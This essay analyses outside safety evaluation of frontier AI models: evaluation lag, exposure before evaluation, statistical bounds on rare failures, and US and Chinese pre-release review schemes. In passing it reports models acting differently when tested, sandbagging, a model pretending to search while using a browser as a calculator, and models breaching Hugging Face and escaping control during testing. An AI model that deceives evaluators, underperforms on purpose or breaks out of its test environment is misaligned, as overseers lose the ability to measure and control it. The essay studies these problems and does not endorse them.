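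The reporting standard proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) would help somewhat. It lists what developers should disclose about benchmarks of chemical and biological capability, including "the length of time allowed for interpreting results before deployment". That period shows whether a bad result could realistically have changed the decision to release. But a developer could disclose it without revealing how long outsiders had to produce the result, so reports should give both periods.

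Some outside evaluation no longer depends on a launch date. METR assessed risks inside AI companies from February to March 2026 and again from August to October. For its first report of this kind, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence. This schedule allows more time for careful work, but a new model may come out before the next exercise.

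### Why testing has become harder

Outside researchers often share a single API connection, which limits how many requests they can send, according to Axios. This limit matters most when testing for rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer on average once in 1,000 independent attempts, a tester who makes 500 attempts has about a 61% chance of missing it. The tester would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

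Computing costs rise as models take on longer tasks. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had used its whole token budget on each of METR's 170 tasks, one pass would have taken 5.4 billion tokens. Actual use would have been lower because many tasks are short, but repeating the harder ones is still expensive. METR can afford such tests partly because developers supply the tokens.

Many tests have also become too easy, and a test can't measure how much better the newest model is once models pass nearly all of it. In November 2025 METR calculated that a hypothetical agent matching the best result any model had achieved on each task would have a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours without the tasks that seemed faulty. Seven months later, the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was above 11 hours.

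Harder tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked to build a tougher cybersecurity benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save money but would test the model on other people's systems.

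Models can also recognise that they are being tested. A model that behaves better under observation will look safer than it is. Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have shown low rates of deception because it recognised the test. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, will look less capable than it is. Reading a model's chain of thought can help detect both problems, but only if it reflects the reasoning that led to the answer.

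METR saw substantial signs that GPT-5.6 Sol was reasoning about its test environment. But it found the model's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A future model with fewer visible faults could worry METR more, since it might have learned to hide them. This argument is reasonable, but it means that no test result would be clearly reassuring. METR proposes deeper access to the developer's internal systems, which more time with the same API would not provide.

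In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should begin during training, since a misaligned model can do damage before release.

### Dependence on the developer's goodwill

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seem "downstream" of companies giving access voluntarily. The companies' goodwill does largely determine how much time and access an evaluator gets, though it wouldn't lower the price of a software flaw.

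An evaluator's agreement with the developer can also limit what the public learns. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from sharing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that depended on non-public information. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone after OpenAI's review, and the two had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential material. But METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had firmer terms for its report on risks inside companies, under which the companies approved which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control.

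From January 1, 2028, the Illinois law SB 315 will require frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A compliance audit does not guarantee evaluators a set number of days with a new model before launch.

### The developers' case for shorter windows

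Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change so much during a window of 20 business days that the evaluation no longer describes what the public gets. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles the final one. Evaluators could then spend a few days checking whether the results still hold for the final model. Researchers don't yet know how similar the two models must be, but this approach seems better than giving up the longer test.

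Access also carries security risks. Evaluators who can train a model or probe its filters learn how to defeat its safeguards, and a leak could help attackers. A model's word probabilities can reveal details of its design to competitors. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own computers, using temporary accounts and recording what evaluators do. Security is a much stronger reason to limit deeper access than to deny another two weeks to an evaluator who already has black-box access.

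Developers can also point out that their testing is much larger than outside evaluations. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and strengthening its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Some tests are impractical for outsiders. To estimate the worst that someone could do with its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them further for harmful tasks, which took computing and expertise that few others have. It asked outsiders to review the method and results rather than repeat the work. The review took several weeks, and the reviewers' recommendations changed the final procedure.

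Reviewing a developer's tests can be a good use of an outsider's limited time. But reviewers depend on the developer for the evidence, so a review works best alongside some tests that outsiders choose and run themselves.

### Does a benchmark score on launch day count?

A score is not an external evaluation if the developer ran the test, even if outsiders wrote the questions. A score that measures only skill doesn't count either, whoever produced it. An automated safety benchmark is harder to classify when an outside company runs it and publishes the result on the day of release.

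This counts as external evaluation under the plain definition of the term. An early score can also be useful. If a model fails against common jailbreaks, evaluators can establish that its safeguards are weak without a month of research.

The argument against counting an automated test as an outside evaluation is that it can miss a great deal. The AI Security Institute warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone. The European code allows "lighter-touch" automated evaluations during a model's life, but they don't have to meet the standards for a full evaluation. If any safety score counted as much as a full evaluation, a developer could reduce the evaluation lag to zero by giving one benchmarking company early access.

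The score should count, with a note on the kind of evaluation it came from. One date should mark the first automated safety result, and another the first evaluation that included serious elicitation and a review of transcripts. Even the automated result should come with the details McCaslin and colleagues ask for, including the exact model version, the safeguards in use, the number of questions and the uncertainty.

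METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would meet the stricter standard, and it appeared 13 days before OpenAI's system card for the general release. But METR did not trust its own measurement of the model's time horizon. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

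## Measuring the gap in days, people exposed and harms missed

A developer or regulator can measure the gap between use and evaluation as a delay, an amount of use, or the number of harmful answers still possible after a test finds none. These measures can rank the same releases differently, so tracking only one may lead them to prioritize the wrong release.

### Evaluation lag

Evaluation lag is the time from a model's public release to the first published outside evaluation of its safety. Anyone can calculate it from those two dates. The lag is negative if the evaluation is published before the public release, as happened when METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol while only trusted partners could use the model.

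It is better to give a separate lag for each kind of risk, because a single figure does not show what the evaluators tested. Outsiders cannot cover everything. Reuel and colleagues found that only developers could report with authority on matters such as the sources of training data. Even where outsiders can test, a model might get a bias evaluation in its first week and never get one for biological weapons.

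The largest measurements of delay come from academic research, which defines delay differently. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical papers. They counted the quarters from the release of the newest model named in a paper's title or abstract to the paper's publication. If a paper said only "GPT-4", they assumed it meant the latest GPT-4 release at the time of publication, which tends to make the lag look shorter. They could calculate a lag for about half the records. The mean rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in mid-2026.

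Part of this rise is automatic. Lag is measured from a model family's last release, so once a developer stops updating a family, the lag of new papers about it grows by one quarter each quarter, even if researchers work just as fast. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the mean would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of families. The move to newer models offset about 56% of this automatic increase. The starting point also exaggerates the rise, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023 and papers about it could hardly have had a long lag.

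Slow research does not fully explain the gap either. The median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. But 62% of the randomised trials studied a discontinued model family. Among papers on families still receiving updates, trials lagged no further behind than other study designs, although this comparison included only 22 trials.

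*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured the gap in capability instead of time, because developers often release a stronger and a weaker model on the same day. It examined 18,574 papers from medicine, law, coding and other fields. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when that paper's researchers ran their tests, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about four points a year.

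The size of that gap is uncertain, because only 18.4% of the papers with available full text gave a testing date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report their dates may also choose newer models, so this smaller gap may not hold for the other papers.

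Both studies show that much of the published evidence describes old models. Such evidence can overstate or understate a newer model's risks, since the newer model may have lost an old fault or gained a dangerous ability. Neither study measures how long the public waits for a first safety evaluation. Both cover all kinds of performance testing, and an average over thousands of papers can rise even if somebody tests every new model within a week.

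### Exposure before evaluation

The unit of exposure before evaluation is the user-day, which is one person using the model on one day. If *u(t)* is the number of daily users *t* days after release, and the first outside evaluation comes out on day *L*, then exposure is the area under the curve of daily users up to that day:

*E* = ∫₀ᴸ *u(t)* d*t*

Drug safety researchers use similar units. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide to investigating suspected side effects, describes measuring exposure by the number of patients or in patient-years.

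Suppose an app gains one million daily users each day for 30 days, then stays at 30 million. Until day 30, the area under the graph of daily users is a triangle, so exposure by day 7 is half of 7 days times 7 million users, or 24.5 million user-days. Exposure reaches 450 million user-days by day 30. Each later day adds 30 million, bringing the total to 750 million by day 40 and 7.14 billion by day 253.

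Now suppose another developer switches on a new model for 500 million daily users at once. By day 7, it has accumulated 3.5 billion user-days. The last column of the table assumes, again for illustration, one serious failure per million user-days.

| Invented release | Evaluation lag | Exposure before evaluation | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New app | 7 days | 24.5 million user-days | about 25 |
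| New app | 40 days | 750 million user-days | 750 |
| New app | 253 days | 7.14 billion user-days | 7,140 |
| New default model | 7 days | 3.5 billion user-days | 3,500 |

The default model's evaluation is almost six times as fast as the app's, which takes 40 days, but the model gets nearly five times as much use before its evaluation is finished. It passes the app's total use over those 40 days in 36 hours. Finishing the evaluation one day sooner avoids 500 million user-days of exposure for the default model and at most 30 million for the app.

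Exposure can also mislead, because models fail at different rates. If the app failed ten times as often as the default model, its 40-day evaluation would come after 7,500 failures, compared with 3,500 for the default model, even though the app was used much less.

Actual exposure is hard to calculate because companies rarely publish daily user counts, but weekly counts set limits on it. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users generate at least 1.2 billion user-days a week, if each person uses it on only one day, and at most 8.4 billion, if everyone uses it daily. For open-weight models, nobody has data on how the number of users changes over time.

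A user-day can also be one short question or eight hours of work by an agent, and software that calls a model through an API has no users to count. The number of requests, where available, is a better basis for estimating failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of requests by the failure rate per request. The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The paper's strict definition counts only harmful answers, while its broadest also counts gibberish, which one tested model produced 6.1% of the time.

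### The rule of three

The failure rate itself is the hardest quantity to find, especially for failures so rare that a test may contain none. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer with probability *p* in each conversation. The chance that *n* independent test conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

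(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in more than 30 patients.

If a model passes 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A product that uses the model for 100 million conversations a day could therefore still have up to 30,000 failures a day. Lowering that bound to one failure a day would take 300 million trials without a failure, which is as many conversations as the product handles in three days.

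The 30,000 is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true number could be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how confusing the two can distort a decision. In their example, an established contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on scans, causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, so the new agent could look twelve times as dangerous because fewer people have had it. A new AI model with a short record and no known harms could wrongly look more dangerous than an old one for the same reason.

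A cautious bound can even make a danger look smaller than it is. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. The researchers' best estimate of that rate, which drew on expert knowledge as well as the data, put her chance at 5.3%. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of plausible rates and how likely each one is. That seems right for AI too, although evaluators have little reliable prior knowledge about a model with new abilities.

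### When a clean test means less than it seems

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but test sets often contain many variations on the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each family of prompts and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 10,000 trials would then be equivalent to about 5,300 independent ones, and the bound in the example would rise to roughly 57,000 failures a day. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate.

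The test conversations must also resemble real ones. Without some link between the two, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks. A set of hard attacks may well overstate the failure rate in everyday use and understate it for a skilled attacker.

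Finally, a test's result depends on whether its graders notice failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a report of none. If an automated grader misses half of a model's harmful answers, the upper bound on the true rate of harmful answers doubles.

Clean results are still useful. By the rule of three, 300 clean independent trials are good evidence against a failure rate above one in 100. Kaur also calculates that one expert campaign could give an evaluator as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts, if it succeeded 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one. Those success rates are illustrative, and evaluators would need to measure the real ones on models whose safety they already knew.

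### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The rule of three treats every refusal alike, but some refused requests are more likely than others to get a harmful answer if repeated. A model may refuse one request every time and give a harmful answer to another once in 1,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict failures among far more requests than they test.

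For each test request, the researchers estimate the probability *p* that the model will produce the harmful behaviour, either by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by reading the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. The line relates the riskiest request's score to the logarithm of the number of requests, so extending it forecasts the highest score in a larger set of requests.

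Risk can grow quickly with the number of requests. Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds once in a million (10^6) attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10^4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, it falls to about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then succeed about once in 60 attempts, although trying each of the first 1,000 once would probably have found nothing.

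Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The average error across all their tests of the riskiest request was larger, at a factor of about 50. A developer could use such forecasts as a warning that a failure is coming, but they are too rough to rule one out.

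Unlike the rule of three, the method doesn't require each trial to pass or fail, but it still assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Attackers break that assumption when they learn from each refusal, and ordinary users break it when they find new uses for a model. The method also assumes that the highest scores keep following the line. The researchers checked it on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but one day of the invented product's use is 100,000 times the size of a 1,000-request test.

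Estimating the probabilities can also require many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when asked each one 10,000 times. To reduce the sampling needed, the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give therefore counts as a thousandth of an answer.

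This method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders normally have only for open-weight models. Angell and colleagues also found that benign rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another.

Developers can make test conversations more realistic by replaying real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from earlier OpenAI models, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. Most of their forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator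 while pretending to search, was 21 times too low.

Outsiders can try the same method with public chat logs. Williams and colleagues found that estimates from a set of 2023 and 2024 logs were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent data. Even realistic simulations can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would happen about ten times a day at 100 million conversations a day.

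### Severity, reversibility and the cost of delay

Evaluation lag, exposure and failure counts don't account for severity unless someone adds it. A day's delay counts the same for a model that can help make a pathogen as for one that only produces insults. A failure count can list those harms separately, but 30,000 insults and one usable weapon recipe still need different weights, which no test provides.

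These measures also leave out whether anyone can undo the harm. Two models may have the same exposure when an evaluator publishes a serious flaw, but one developer can correct its hosted model that afternoon, while the other has released open weights and can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Exposure also continues after an evaluation is published. If a developer takes another month to fix the flaw, exposure before evaluation doesn't include that month, although users face the same danger with more warning.

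The measures also don't count the benefits of using a model. During a user-day of exposure, someone may also get useful medical information or finish their work. If a developer holds a model back until testing is complete, exposure before evaluation is zero, but users miss any benefits the model would have provided in the meantime.

In Kaur's method, a regulator accounts for the harm of delay by judging how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one. Suppose the regulator considers it 100 times worse and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. If "unsafe" means failing once in 100 trials and "acceptable" means failing half as often, the regulator needs 915 trials without a failure before allowing release. If "unsafe" means failing once in 10,000 trials, and "acceptable" still means half as often, the regulator needs about 92,000.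 A regulator who considers the unsafe release only ten times worse needs half as many trials in either case.

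## Review before release: the argument and the existing schemes

Review before release means that outsiders examine a model before the public can use it. This can reduce exposure before evaluation to zero, but it makes people wait for the model.

The argument for accepting that cost has four premises:

1. Evaluation can find some serious harms in advance.
2. Those harms would occur, or become irreversible, before anyone corrected the model.
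3. The developer's own testing is not enough.
4. The harm avoided outweighs the cost of delay.

Drug approval and aircraft certification have required outside review for decades, and their history contains evidence for and against each premise.

### Finding harms in advance

Many harms appear only after people start using a model. Dependence on a chatbot can build up over weeks, and nobody can test everything that hundreds of millions of people will do with a model. Even OpenAI's simulations, which replayed real conversations, underestimated the frequency of one behaviour by a factor of 21.

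Drug regulators know this problem well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, after a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Trials before approval often involve only a few thousand people. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence), or 80,000 cases among 80 million patients.

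The premise is only that evaluation can find some harms, and the objection does not refute that. Before a model is released, experts can test whether it finds and exploits software flaws. Review before release is therefore much better suited to dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards than to dependence. The FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects after it approves a drug, and reviewers of AI models would have to do something similar.

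The FDA's best-known success came partly from waiting. In 1960 and 1961 one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because the company had not shown that it was safe. Doctors in Germany and Australia, not Kelsey, discovered that the drug caused birth defects, after it had harmed thousands of babies. Americans were mostly spared because other countries used the drug first. When an AI model launches everywhere on the same day, reviewers can't learn from earlier use in other countries, so they have to find the danger themselves.

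### Correcting a model after release

Most AI releases are easier to reverse than drug releases. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user within hours, whereas Merck had to recall pills that patients already had at home. If correction is that easy, it may be better to release early and fix what goes wrong.

But the developer has to notice the problem first. Someone who gets help with a weapon has no reason to report it, and may keep the instructions after the developer has fixed the model. A thief who used the model to copy a hospital's records still has them after the fix. Quick correction is usually enough for rude or inaccurate answers. The second premise holds when one failure could do great damage or is likely to stay hidden.

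The argument for review before release also applies to open-weight models, whatever the type of failure, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. If regulators could review only one kind of release, open-weight releases would be a strong candidate.

### The limits of the developer's own tests

A developer knows its model better than any outside evaluator does. It has the training data, the internal test results and far more computing power, and it may have spent months looking for faults. An evaluator with a week and API access could easily miss what the company's own staff already know.

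The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, long accepted a version of this argument. It lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, since they understand the aircraft and the agency lacks the staff to do it all. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and FAA officials did not fully understand the final version when the agency certified the aircraft in 2017. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

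That is evidence against relying on a developer that is in a hurry to sell, and equally against assuming that outside approval solves the problem. The FAA approved the aircraft, but its reviewers depended on the company for information and missed a late change. Someone reviewing an AI model could make the same mistake by testing an early version or reading only the documents the developer chooses.

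Outsiders can also contribute to an evaluation without knowing the model better than its developer. Government hackers, for example, know attack methods that their agencies keep secret, so they may recognise an ability that the company's testers would not think to test for.

Some advocates put more weight on companies' motives than on knowledge. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, argued that AI companies could not be trusted to set the rules for public safety. They asked for mandatory, independent audits. Among other evidence, they cited recent cases of models escaping human control, which show that company testing can fail but not that an outsider would have caught the problem.

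### The cost of waiting

The fourth premise is a comparison, and it helps to write it down. Let *p* be the probability that a model has a serious flaw its developer missed, *d* the chance that a review finds it, and *H* the harm the flaw would do before anyone corrected it. Let *b* be the benefit lost for each day of delay and *T* the number of days. Review is worth the wait if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *b* × *T*

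Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of models have such a flaw, a review finds it 30% of the time, and the review takes 30 days. To justify the delay, the harm would have to be worth more than 5,000 days of the model's benefits. If the model has alarming new abilities, so that the chance of a flaw is 20% and the chance of finding it is 50%, the threshold falls to 300 days. This is a reason to review a few models carefully rather than review every update.

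Waiting does less harm than it seems to, for two reasons. People keep the old model in the meantime, so *b* is only the improvement the new one brings. *T* counts only the days that the review adds, so it can be close to zero if outside reviewers work while the developer finishes its own tests.

Another criticism, made in Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), is that limits on releasing American models threaten to slow innovation and hand a victory to Chinese competitors. If every launch were delayed by a fixed 30 days, a developer would lose a month of its lead once. The lead would keep shrinking only if the delay grew or if it also slowed work on the next model, for instance because the company needed revenue from the last one.

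Drug approval shows how review delays can grow. Patients have long complained that people die waiting for medicines that turn out to work. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and review times fell sharply, because much of the delay had been applications waiting for a reviewer. The FDA still aims to take about ten months to review an ordinary new drug, and many AI models would be out of date by then. A workable review of AI has to be much faster and needs enough staff to stay fast.

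### What the existing schemes require

The main schemes differ in when outsiders look at a model and in whether anyone can stop its release.

| Scheme | Timing | Who examines the model or company | Formal power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal agencies | None |
| China's assessment and filing | Before public launch in mainland China | The provider or a contractor, then regulators | Yes |
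| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, from 2028 | Independent auditors | None |
| Standing access | Continuous, starting in training | Resident or visiting assessors | Depends on the contract or law |

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House was also drafting an executive order. It postponed a signing ceremony planned for May 21 over concerns about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

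The executive order President Trump signed on June 2 allows the government up to 30 days with a model. The May draft had allowed up to 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the scheme. Agencies first develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model crosses the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators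 of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early.

Summaries of the order often describe its timing misleadingly. The 30 days fall before the developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners", not before its public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* says the order asks companies to share models "before they are released to the public". Taft begins with similar wording but gives the order's actual timing further down. The wording about public release isn't false, since partners normally get the model before the public does, but it suggests that the review ends at launch.

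OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally 13 days after its trusted partners got it, and free users waited 41 days. A review that finished before the partners' preview would have given defenders weeks to patch their systems. But it would have missed the August version of Luna, which most people used. A review timed for partners fully protects the public only if someone checks later changes.

"Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, and because the scheme is voluntary, a developer could offer three days or none. Nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, another law firm's summary, adds that the order creates no new civil liability and does not deal with AI governance outside cybersecurity. So a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen, but was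 mediocre at hacking, might never meet the threshold.

The order does not require agencies to publish their findings either. A classified review can reduce harm by leading a developer to fix a flaw, but it does not change evaluation lag, because the public still has no outside evaluation to read.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful. It argues that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" but sets up what one would need, a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The point is fair, since no licensing system can work without such a test. But this test is classified, so outsiders can't judge how good it is.

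The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of developers than of the agency they were checking. It also asks NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order lacks.

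### The framework that companies had to remember

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official said they met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Officials showed the framework to selected companies on August 4. Attendees could not photograph or scan the document, so they have largely had to rely on memory.

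Most of what is known about the contents comes from their accounts. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release, a practice the 737 MAX case supports.

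The framework leaves out open models and expressly avoids restricting them after release. On the second premise this is backwards, because nobody can correct open weights once they are released. In favor of the choice, outsiders can test an open model without permission, at least after its release, and restrictions on American open models would not affect Chinese ones. But neither reason helps if the first evaluation finds something dangerous in a file that thousands of people already have. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

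Secrecy is also a problem for smaller developers, because a company that was not at the meeting can't prepare for a review whose terms it has never seen. Nolan (2026) reports critics' warning that Washington may be "quietly deciding who gets a head start" in the AI race. Many companies with less advanced systems may fall outside the framework, which would spare them the review but also keep them out of the discussions.

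The number of developers taking part is not publicly known. In late August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Companies were also unsure which models count. One source paraphrased the definition to Axios as "you know what I mean" (*Scoop*, September 9, 2026). The final text also gave companies no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models cause before release.

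CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had not published the framework. It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to UK AISI, which depends on this sharing.

Meanwhile, the White House added a second voluntary scheme. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The phrase "morally binding" suggests that no court would enforce the commitment.

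### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

Whether the American scheme is really voluntary is in dispute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bases its case on the sequence of events. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, although chief executive Sam Altman said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

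People with different politics read these events the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary preapproval regime from the start, regardless of its wording. Just Security had argued that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory preclearance without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. The Commerce Department's action suggests a way around this obstacle, because it used export controls, a power the government already had, against particular models.

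"Licensing" is a reasonable description of at least the GPT-5.6 case, because the company wanted to launch and waited until the government agreed. But two companies in one month are not enough to show that there is a settled system. GPT-6 Astra also went first to a limited set of organisations, but a phased launch doesn't by itself show that anyone in government demanded it.

The events also show a risk that the four premises leave out, that a government might misuse its power over a launch. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration able to hold up a developer's revenue can extract concessions, first for good purposes and later to control speech. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example that no public rule would prevent, in which officials secretly name one political party's national committee a trusted partner and refuse the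 other's.

These objections apply more to secret, unlimited discretion than to review itself. The Center itself wants Congress to let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. With published criteria and a deadline, a developer could tell whether officials had treated it fairly. Officials could publish the criteria without publishing the test questions, so the need to keep the tests secret does not explain why the whole framework is secret.

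Congress has considered giving review legal force. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, a step that the groups that wrote to Senate leaders opposed.

### China's assessment and filing

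China has required something closer to a licence since August 15, 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. Before offering the public in mainland China a service that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the process.

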